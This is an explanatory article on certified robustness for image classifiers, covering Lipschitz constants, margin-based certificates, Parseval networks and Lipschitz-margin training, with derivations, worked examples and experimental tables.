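# Training certifiably robust classifiers by adding a Lipschitz-scaled margin to the wrong logits

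## Margins, Lipschitz constants and certified radii

Certified training with Lipschitz margins is a family of methods for building neural-network classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. These methods use the gap between the network's top two scores for an input and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the gap is large enough relative to the constant, no small change to the input can alter the predicted class. Researchers use this fact to check finished networks, and they also build it into the training loss so that networks pass the check more often.

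### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. F(x) denotes the list of logits, and F_i(x) denotes the logit of class i.

During training, a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

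p_i = e^(F_i) / Σ_j e^(F_j)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true class y and the logarithm is natural. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the average loss over the training examples.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. The most important difference is the margin, M(x) = F_y(x) − max_{i≠y} F_i(x), which is the logit of the true class y minus that of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. The prediction is correct if the margin is positive.

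Suppose a classifier gives an input logits of (3.0, 2.0, 0.5) for three classes, the first of which is the true one. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. The cross-entropy is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and the margin is 1.0. By the ordinary standard, this example is classified reasonably well.

### Surviving attacks and holding a certificate

A small, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip a classifier's prediction even when no person would notice the change. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two groups, one led by Biggio and the other by Szegedy, which reported it independently in 2013 and 2014. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ, and its size here is its Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common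 limit is 36/255, or about 0.141. This allows an attacker to move a single colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or to spread smaller changes over the whole picture.

A standard way to test a network is to attack it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the permitted distance. Adversarial training adds the perturbed inputs found this way to the training data. But the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate, so a network that withstands one search may fail against a better one. This has happened repeatedly. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) cites an analysis by Athalye and colleagues of defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, which found soon after the acceptances were announced that many of them did not protect their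 networks adequately.

A certificate is a radius, computed from the network itself, within which no perturbation changes the prediction, including perturbations nobody has tried. Brau and colleagues stress that being hard to fool and being certifiable are logically independent. A network may resist every known attack even if there is no way to prove that it will resist the next one. Conversely, a linear classifier can be certified because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny.

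Techniques for producing certificates differ greatly in how much computation they need. Exact verification of networks with ReLU activations (functions that replace negative values by zero) is NP-complete, which rules it out for large networks. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and one input can require as many as 100,000 samples (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*). A Lipschitz certificate needs one ordinary evaluation of the network per input and a constant that the user computes once, in advance.

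### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the list of logits by at most 0.2. Computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable, so certifiers work with a Lipschitz bound, a number that is at least as large as the constant. Too large a bound costs nothing in validity, although it makes the certificates smaller. Too low a bound can make them false.

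The standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is computed from the Lipschitz constants of its layers. A linear layer computes Wx + b. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has a spectral norm of 3. Convolutions are also linear, so the same definition applies to them. Software usually estimates the norm by power iteration, which uses repeated matrix-vector products. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

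Now let one layer g feed another layer f, with constants L_g and L_f. Applying the definition twice gives

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L_f · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L_f · L_g · ‖x − x′‖

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a plain stack of linear layers and ReLUs, this bound is the product of the linear layers' spectral norms. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the triangle inequality shows that the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most the sum of the branches' bounds. The method does not extend to standard transformers, because ordinary dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

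The product bound takes little compute but is typically loose (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*), because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same direction most. For example, if the first of two matrices doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2 and the product bound is 4. But the two layers together return every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

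Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that in a small, ordinarily trained image classifier, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the true constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97. Most of that gap came from the loose bound rather than from using a single constant for all inputs.

A certifier can instead use a local constant, which is valid only near the input in question. A local constant is never larger than the global one, but the certifier has to compute it for each input. Leino and colleagues proved that local constants are in principle unnecessary. For any finite set of points that one classifier can certify with local constants, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with a global constant. In their construction, the score grows in proportion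 to the distance from the boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, or that the product bound will be tight enough to certify the points.

### The certificate and its proof

A margin of at least √2·L·ε rules out a change of prediction within distance ε. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this central result in a few lines.

Let δ be any perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and let i be any wrong class. Write a for the resulting change in the true class's logit and b for the change in the logit of class i. After the perturbation, the gap between the two logits is

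F_y(x) − F_i(x) + a − b

The logit vector changes by at most L·ε, by the definition of L. Since a and b are the changes in two of the logits, a² + b² ≤ L²ε². The gap shrinks by b − a, which is at most |a| + |b|. We also have (|a| + |b|)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side minus the left side is (|a| − |b|)², which cannot be negative. Therefore |a| + |b| ≤ √2·L·ε.

The gap at x was at least M(x), so the gap after the perturbation is at least M(x) − √2·L·ε. If the margin is at least √2·L·ε, no wrong class can overtake the true one. At exact equality a tie remains possible, and a strictly larger margin excludes that too. Solving for the distance gives the certified radius:

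R(x) = M(x) / (√2·L)

The factor √2 appears because L·ε bounds the Euclidean norm of the two logits' combined change. In the worst case, the true logit falls by L·ε/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. If each logit could move by the full L·ε at once, the factor would be 2. Leino and colleagues' simplest construction adds a separate bound for each logit, which they describe as conservative before deriving a tighter one.

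The factor √2 also has a geometric explanation. The difference F_y − F_i is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2. Luo and colleagues use the same argument for other p-norms and obtain a factor of 2^(1−1/p), which is √2 in the Euclidean case (p = 2) and 2 when distance means the largest change to any single value (p = ∞).

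For the running example, suppose the network has a Lipschitz bound of L = 2 and the target radius, the distance at which we want a certificate, is ε = 0.5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3.0 − 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Certified radius | 1.0 / (√2 · 2) | 0.354 |
| Margin required at radius 0.5 | √2 · 2 · 0.5 | 1.414 |
| Cross-entropy | −log 0.69 | 0.37 |

The input is correctly classified but not certified at radius 0.5. Within that distance, the bound allows the true logit to fall by 0.707, to 2.293, and the runner-up to rise to 2.707. This does not show that a successful attack exists, because the bound may be loose and there may be no nearby input at which both logits move that way.

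### A bound for each pair of classes

The proof treats all wrong classes alike, although some are much harder to confuse with the true class than others. A finer version looks inside the last layer, which computes each logit as F_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i. Here h(x) is the output of the layers below, w_i is the row of weights for class i, and b_i is a constant. The difference between two logits is then (w_y − w_i)·h(x) plus a constant. If L_h bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers below, this difference changes by at most K_yi times the distance moved in the input, with

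K_yi = ‖w_y − w_i‖ · L_h

An input x is certified at radius ε if F_y(x) − F_i(x) > K_yi·ε for every wrong class i. Murray (2026) states the check in this form in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, and Tsuzuku and colleagues already used the class-pair bound K_yi for their measurements in 2018. The certified radius is the smallest of the ratios (F_y − F_i)/K_yi. A class with a lower logit than the runner-up can set this radius if its weights lie far from those of the true class.

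In this version, K_yi is at most √2 times L, the product bound for the full network. The difference w_y − w_i equals the transposed last-layer weight matrix times a vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the length of w_y − w_i is at most √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, and multiplying by L_h gives the bound on K_yi. When the weight rows for the two classes are similar, K_yi is much smaller than this bound.

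### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. At test time the certifier uses the class with the highest logit and doesn't need the true label. If a network misclassifies an image of a cat as a dog by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every input in the neighbourhood as a dog.

Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Papers also call it certified robust accuracy (CRA) or verified robust accuracy (VRA). It depends on the radius, so the running example counts towards certified accuracy at 0.3 but not at 0.5. If the bound is valid, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack, which can be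 higher because an attack may miss a perturbation that works.

Certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. In the 2021 experiments of Leino and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, had 96.9% accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 0.3, but its certified accuracy at that radius was 0.0%. They also computed a Lipschitz bound of about 12 million for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With that bound, a certificate at radius 36/255 would need a margin in the millions. Training with the certificate built into the objective reduced the bound to 15.8. Most later work uses layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. Murray notes that by 2026 Lipschitz-based certification had reached networks with billions of parameters.

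### What ordinary training leaves out

A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around a single CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For ResNet-56, a conventional network, the margin was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

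Cross-entropy cannot distinguish these two situations, because it depends only on the logits. In the running example, doubling every weight and bias in the last layer changes the logits to (6.0, 4.0, 1.0). The margin rises to 2.0 and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.13. But the Lipschitz bound also doubles, from 2 to 4, so the certified radius stays at 0.354. The decision boundary does not move. Ordinary training still rewards the larger margin, because its loss does not penalize the increase in L.

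## Parseval networks: a bounded network without a required margin

Ordinary training does not limit a network's Lipschitz constant. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) keeps the constant of every hidden layer close to 1, so that the product bound on the whole network's constant cannot grow exponentially with depth. The training loss is still cross-entropy on the unmodified logits, so no example has to reach a particular margin. The name comes from Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to matrices that are not square.

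### A bound on the loss under perturbation

The method's theory concerns the loss rather than the predicted class. It needs one extra constant, λ, which limits how fast cross-entropy can change as the logits change. In the Euclidean norm, λ is at most √2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for each wrong class. The wrong-class probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, so their squares sum to at most (1 − p_y)². The squared length of the gradient is therefore at most 2(1 − p_y)², which never exceeds 2.

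A perturbation of size ε moves the logits by at most L·ε, and the loss then changes by at most λ times that distance:

loss at x + δ ≤ loss at x + √2·L·ε

Averaging over examples gives the paper's result that the expected worst-case loss exceeds the expected clean loss by at most λ·L·ε. Cisse and colleagues concluded that a small L limits the damage an attacker can do. They also cited a result by Xu and Mannor in which a smaller L tightens a bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data.

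The product √2·L·ε is also the margin that the certificate requires. In the loss bound, it only limits how much the loss can increase, and the bound holds whether an example's margin is tiny or large.

### The penalty and its update step

For each hidden layer with weight matrix W, the method uses the penalty

R(W) = (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty depends only on the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest of these is the spectral norm. If W has fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot equal I, but the penalty is still lowest when the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. All the singular values that W can have are then 1.

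Fixing the lengths of the rows at 1 would not be enough to keep the spectral norm at 1. A matrix with two identical rows of length 1 has a spectral norm of √2, because moving the input along their shared direction changes both outputs.

Minimizing the penalty fully after every training step would be expensive, and it could carry the weights far from where the training step had put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore take one small step after each ordinary update:

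W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 fall and positive values below 1 rise. With β = 0.0003, the setting for the CIFAR datasets, a singular value of 0.9 becomes 0.90005. Brau and colleagues point out that the same formula with β = 1/2 is a step of Björck–Bowie orthogonalization, a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Two such steps take 0.9 to 0.9855 and then to 0.9997. Parseval training instead accumulates many thousands of tiny corrections, while the classification loss keeps moving the weights elsewhere.

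In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the corrections kept the singular values tightly concentrated around 1. Ordinary training spread them widely, with nearly as many small values as large ones. For these wide layers, Cisse and colleagues saved computation by correcting a random 30% of the rows at a time.

### Convolutions and layers that add their inputs

A convolution multiplies each small window of its input by the same matrix W. Neighbouring windows overlap, so for a one-dimensional input and a window of three values, each value appears in up to three windows. Copying out the windows can therefore multiply the input's Euclidean norm by up to √3, and the layer's Lipschitz bound would be √3 even with the spectral norm of W kept at 1. Cisse and colleagues divide the layer's output by this factor, which is √(2k + 1) for a window of width 2k + 1.

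Residual networks need a different correction because each residual block adds its input x to a transformed version f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the sum is 2, and the bound for twelve such blocks in a row is 2¹², or 4,096. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which brings the bound for each block back to 1. The network learns these weights, and after each gradient step the training algorithm moves them to the nearest values that meet both conditions.

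The last layer is an exception. Cisse and colleagues applied ordinary weight decay to it, which discourages large weights but doesn't bound the weight matrix's spectral norm.

### The 2017 experiments

The main experiments used wide residual networks, with 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 layers for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. Cisse and colleagues measured its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), where x is the image and δ is the perturbation, so a lower SNR means a stronger attack. At an SNR of 40 the perturbation is 1% as long as the image vector, and at 33 it is about 2.2%.

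| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | SNR about 40 | SNR about 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary with adversarial training | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval with adversarial training | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
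| CIFAR-100, ordinary with adversarial training | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval with adversarial training | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

Without adversarial training, the Parseval networks were more accurate under attack than ordinary networks on all three datasets, with the largest gain on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training mattered more against the stronger attack, and on CIFAR-100 adding Parseval regularization to it lowered accuracy under that attack from 51.78% to 39.56%. The weighted averages also mattered, since with the orthogonality penalty alone, CIFAR-10 accuracy under the stronger attack was 61.38%, lower than the ordinary network's.

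Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks are also more accurate than ordinary ones on clean images from every dataset, and they give 98.44% for SVHN. Their table lists 98.13%, slightly below the ordinary network's accuracy.

Surviving a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) attacked an ordinary MNIST classifier with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. Its accuracy was 70.2% after 100 attack steps and 0.05% after 1,000. Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) found that a Parseval network trained on SVHN withstood an iterative attack no better than a network trained with weight decay.

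### Why the bound does not yield a useful certificate

Cisse and colleagues reported accuracy under attack but no certified radii. Certifying one of their networks would first require establishing its Lipschitz bound, because the penalty brings the singular values near 1 without fixing them there. The bound is the product of the layers' norms, so if each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.05, it would be about 3.9. Measuring the norms after training would still give a valid bound, but the larger bound would mean smaller certified radii.

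Batch normalization causes a larger problem. This layer divides each channel of its input by that channel's standard deviation, measured during training, and multiplies the result by a learned scale. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learned scale is 1, the layer amplifies differences in that channel tenfold. It can therefore undo the constraint on the weights before it, because halving those weights also halves the standard deviation, and the division restores the original size. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the Parseval experiments used batch normalization, which the theory did not cover.

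Even if L were exact and small, it would not determine how far the predictions are from changing. Doubling the weights and biases in the last layer of the running example left the certified radius at 0.354, and scaling them down also leaves it unchanged.

| Last layer multiplied by | Logits | L | Margin | Certified radius | Clean loss | Bound on loss at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.354 | 0.37 | 1.79 |
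| 1/2 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| 1/10 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.99 | 1.13 |

All three networks make the same prediction for every input, so they are equally robust, even though the bound on the loss under perturbation falls from 1.79 to 1.13. Tsuzuku and colleagues objected in 2018 that analyzing a continuously varying loss does not show whether an adversarial perturbation exists, because a perturbation either changes the predicted class or does not.

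Their objection applies to the average loss, but for a single example the bound implies a weak certificate. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.693, the true class has a probability above one half, so the network must predict it. In the first row of the table, the loss can rise by 0.32 before it reaches that level, which guarantees a radius of 0.32/(√2·2), or about 0.11. The margin guarantees a radius of 0.354 for the same network.

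Parseval training does not reward a margin that is large relative to L. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 but no margin in its training objective may be "certifiable but useless", since its certificates can be correct but close to zero. Qian and Wegman's full method limits the Lipschitz constant and adds a loss term that rewards a larger gap between the top two logits. They tested these two parts separately on MNIST.

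| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Average gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.7% | 2.8 | 20.3% |
| Without the gap term | 99.2% | 2.2 | 8.9% |
| Without the limit on the weights | 99.4% | 68.3 | 0% |

The attack had 1,000 steps and the same length limit of 3. Removing the gap term cut accuracy under attack by more than half, even though the Lipschitz limit was still in place. Removing the Lipschitz limit produced an enormous gap and no robustness. Qian and Wegman could not obtain a Parseval network to test, but they regard one as roughly their method without the gap term and with a stricter rule for the weights. A Parseval network would also lack two of their changes to the architecture, so the second row is only an indirect estimate of how one would do.

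### Whether every singular value should be one

A certificate only requires singular values of at most 1, but the Parseval penalty also pushes small ones up. Tsuzuku and colleagues argued that this stops a layer from damping features irrelevant to the task, and cited work by Wang and colleagues linking such features to adversarial perturbations. For example, if the brightness of the background has no bearing on the class, a layer with a square orthogonal matrix still passes on differences in brightness at full strength. The objection is weaker for a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, which has to discard some directions whatever its singular values are.

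The 2017 measurements are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Cisse and colleagues counted how many dimensions they needed to capture 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs on CIFAR-10. In the third layer of a fully connected network, they needed 81.9% of the available dimensions with Parseval training and 0.5% with weight decay. They concluded that Parseval training makes better use of the network's capacity, but the count doesn't measure how many of the extra dimensions helped with classification.

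During training, the gradient of the loss passes backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by the transpose of its weight matrix. If no singular value exceeds 1, this multiplication can shrink the gradient but never lengthen it. If each of 28 layers shortened it by 10%, about 5% of its length would reach the first layer. An orthogonal matrix preserves the gradient's length, and *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) gives this as the reason to use orthogonal matrices in 1-Lipschitz networks, which are prone to vanishing gradients.

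*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) partly answers the objection about useless features. It considers networks with one output and spectral norms of at most 1, whose output changes at the maximum permitted rate, 1, at almost every input. It proves that each weight matrix in such a network can be replaced by one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function the network computes. Requiring orthogonality therefore does not exclude any of the functions these networks can compute. Most classifiers do not change at the maximum rate everywhere, so the theorem does not settle whether orthogonality restricts them.

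Orthogonal weights worked better in their experiments. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to score real images as far above generated ones as possible. With an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, the score difference on MNIST was 1.36 when they only capped the largest singular value and 2.16 when they set all singular values to 1. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.62 to 2.08. Like classification, this task depends on how large a score difference a bounded network can produce.

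Orthogonal weights alone do not preserve gradients. ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so Anil and colleagues replaced it with sorting, which only reorders values. For convolutions, according to *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), making the reshaped weight matrix orthogonal, as Parseval training tries to do, bounds the Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee that gradients keep their length. Many of the 1-Lipschitz layers that later replaced the penalty are orthogonal, but some of the constructions that Brau and colleagues list in 2026 only cap the singular values at 1.

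## Lipschitz-margin training: the loss and its gradients

Parseval training limits the Lipschitz constant but does not require a margin. Lipschitz-margin training (LMT), from Tsuzuku and colleagues, combines both in one loss. It raises the logit of every wrong class by the margin needed for a certificate at the chosen radius, then applies ordinary cross-entropy. Training can lower this loss by widening the network's margin or reducing its Lipschitz bound.

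### The loss step by step

The user first chooses a target radius, c. For a training image x with true class y, the training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the logits F_i(x).
2. Compute the Lipschitz bound L from the current weights.
3. Add √2·c·L to every logit except the true class's.
4. Apply softmax and cross-entropy to the inflated logits.
5. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, including their effect on L, and update them.

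One value of L serves the whole batch of images. Written out, the loss for one image is

ℓ = −log[ e^(F_y) / (e^(F_y) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i + √2·c·L)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(F_y) gives a more convenient form:

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(F_i − F_y + √2·c·L))

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, wrote ordinary cross-entropy this way to show that the loss rewards large differences between the true logit and the others. Setting c to zero recovers their formula.

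The running example has logits (3.0, 2.0, 0.5) and L = 2. With c = 0.5, LMT adds 1.414 to each wrong logit, so the inflated logits are (3.0, 3.41, 1.91). The probability of the true class falls from 0.69 to 0.35, and the loss rises from 0.37 to 1.05. LMT treats this image as an error because a wrong class has the highest inflated logit.

At test time nothing is added. The inflation needs the true label, which is unknown by then, and the certificate uses the plain logits.

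Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 1.414 from the true logit would give the same loss as adding it to both wrong ones. Most recent work subtracts from the true logit. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss that subtracts a fixed offset from the true logit and divides all the logits by a temperature.

### Certification as a classification problem

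The inflated logits rank the true class first if F_y > F_i + √2·c·L for every wrong class i. This is equivalent to M > √2·c·L, and dividing by √2·L gives R > c, where R is the certified radius. So the inflated logits classify an image correctly exactly when the network classifies it correctly with a certified radius greater than c. If R equals c, the top two inflated logits are tied.

Tsuzuku and colleagues infer that LMT maximizes the number of training points certified at c if the original training maximizes the number classified correctly. Cross-entropy doesn't count errors directly, so this holds only approximately. We can work out how good the approximation is from the loss.

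Suppose an image is not certified beyond c. Then at least one wrong class has an inflated logit at least as high as the true one, so at least one term in the sum is 1 or more. The loss is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.693. Every other image has a loss above zero. If u is the share of uncertified images in the training set, counting misclassified ones, the average loss is at least u·log 2, which gives

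u ≤ average loss / log 2

An average loss of 0.10 guarantees that at most 14.4% of the training images are uncertified, but an average of 0.693 or more gives no guarantee. One badly misclassified image can weaken the bound considerably, since an image with a loss of 6.93 adds as much to the average as ten images that barely fail certification.

A loss below log 2 proves that an image is certified, but a certified image can have a higher loss. The running example has a certified radius of 0.354, so it meets a target of 0.3. Its inflated logits at that target are (3.0, 2.85, 1.35), and its loss is 0.72, which is above log 2 (0.69) because the two wrong classes together outweigh the true one. With N classes, the loss of a certified image can be anything up to log N. *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Kesidis, Miller and Xiang, 2019) points out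 that minimizing this kind of loss doesn't guarantee that every training image reaches the required margin, and suggests increasing the weight of the images that fall short and training again.

Brau and colleagues describe the inflated loss as a smooth version of the hinge loss max(0, √2·c·L − M), the amount by which the margin M falls short of the target √2·c·L. The inflated loss is never below the hinge loss and never more than log N above it. Unlike the hinge loss, which is zero once an image meets the target, the inflated loss continues to reward a wider margin.

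### The bound on L must be valid

The guarantee about the uncertified share holds only if L is a true upper bound. Suppose the software computes L = 1 for the running example when the network's Lipschitz constant is really 2. Training then adds only 0.707 to the wrong logits, and the loss is 0.65. Because this is below log 2, the image appears certified at radius 0.5, although its margin supports a radius of only 0.354.

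This is a real possibility during training, because Tsuzuku and colleagues use a running estimate from power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below. Using the guarantee requires computing a valid L for the finished network and then averaging the loss over the training set again. The average displayed during training can't be used because it mixes losses from many different sets of weights. The result also covers only the training images.

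If L is valid, the inflated loss at an image is also an upper bound on the ordinary cross-entropy after any perturbation of size at most c. Such a perturbation can raise each difference F_i − F_y by at most √2·c·L, and cross-entropy increases with each of these differences. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the same argument for certified training in general, where worst-case logit differences give a bound on the worst-case loss.

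For the running example, this bound is 1.05, while the one behind Parseval networks is 1.79. The inflated loss is always tighter because LMT multiplies only the wrong-class terms inside the logarithm by e^(√2·c·L). The Parseval bound adds √2·c·L to the clean loss, which multiplies every term inside the logarithm by that factor, including the 1 from the true class.

### What the gradients do

Let p_i be the softmax probabilities computed from the inflated logits. The derivatives with respect to the logits have the same form as in ordinary cross-entropy:

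∂ℓ/∂F_y = −(1 − p_y) and ∂ℓ/∂F_i = p_i for each wrong class

The loss also depends on L, which appears in every wrong logit with the coefficient √2·c. Adding up the contributions gives

∂ℓ/∂L = √2·c·Σ_{i≠y} p_i = √2·c·(1 − p_y)

This derivative is never negative, so the loss on every training image pushes L down. The push is close to its maximum, √2·c, when the true class's probability p_y is low, and it fades as p_y approaches 1. Hard examples therefore do the most to reduce L, while the usual gradient terms widen the margin.

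| Running example | Ordinary cross-entropy | LMT, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.12 |
| Derivatives for the logits | −0.31, 0.25, 0.06 | −0.65, 0.53, 0.12 |
| Derivative for L | 0 | 0.46 |

All the derivatives for the logits have about doubled. The ratio between the two wrong classes is unchanged because the same amount was added to both logits. The image would reach the target if the margin grew from 1.0 to 1.414 with L still at 2, or if L fell from 2 to 1.414 with the margin still at 1.0. In practice, the margin and L depend on the same weights, so a training step changes both.

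In a plain stack of layers, L is the product of the spectral norms, so the loss's gradient through L reaches every layer. Let v be the unit vector that a weight matrix W stretches most, and let u be the unit vector in the direction of Wv. If the largest singular value is unique, the derivative of the spectral norm with respect to W is uvᵀ. Subtracting a small multiple of uvᵀ from W lowers that singular value and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike the Parseval penalty, LMT therefore doesn't push small singular values up.

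### Why rescaling no longer helps

Ordinary training can lower its loss by enlarging the last layer, with no gain in certified radius. When a factor s multiplies that layer's weights and biases, and with them the logits and L, the LMT loss becomes

ℓ(s) = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(−s·(F_y − F_i − √2·c·L)))

The bracket in the exponent is the gap to class i minus the required margin. If the image is certified, every bracket is positive, so a larger s lowers the loss. If the image falls short of the target, at least one bracket is negative, so the loss grows without limit as s increases.

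| Last layer multiplied by | Ordinary cross-entropy | LMT, c = 0.3 | LMT, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 4.16 |

The certified radius is 0.354 in every row. A training set normally contains images on both sides of the target. Enlarging the logits lowers the loss on certified images but eventually raises it on the others, so the network can't lower its average loss indefinitely this way, and the scale settles where the two effects balance.

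This protection depends on scaling the added margin with L, because enlarging the last layer's weights is enough to reach any fixed margin. Kesidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a loss that demanded a fixed margin and did not limit L. Every training image reached the required margin, whether that was 50 or 150. On images perturbed by a one-step attack, accuracy was 10.08% with either margin, compared with 6.02% after ordinary training. The experiment is only a loose parallel to LMT, because the loss was a plain difference of logits without softmax and the attacks were prepared on a different network.

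### Why the plain loss can stall

At the start of training, the logits are nearly equal and few images are classified correctly. If √2·c·L is 5 and there are ten classes, the true class has a probability of about 0.0007 on the inflated logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to L is then close to its maximum for almost every image. These gradients have the same sign and add up over the batch, while the logit gradients from images of different classes partly cancel. Training may therefore reduce L before the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

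Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018), in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, observed such a delay when they trained a network with four fully connected layers on MNIST with c = 1.0. The LMT loss did not fall during the first 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and the average margin reached the required size only around epoch 35. They reported that LMT could hardly reach targets of 0.5 or more on MNIST. Their printed algorithm adds the full amount to every wrong logit from the start, without the two stabilizers that Tsuzuku and colleagues describe in an appendix. The architecture may matter as well, since Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a median certified radius of 1.02 with a small convolutional network.

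Ono and colleagues addressed this by adding the margin only to the runner-up logit. In the running example, this gives logits of (3.0, 3.41, 0.5) and a loss of 0.95 instead of 1.05. If the runner-up stays below the true class after the addition, every other wrong logit would too if given the same margin, so an uncertified image still has a loss of at least log 2. With this change, the average margin on MNIST met the requirement from the fifth epoch. On SVHN with c = 0.2, test accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 78.5% for their version of LMT. Under attack, the variant was more accurate for perturbations up to a length of about 0.7, and LMT was slightly more accurate beyond that. The variant did not reach robustness targets of 2 and 10 on MNIST.

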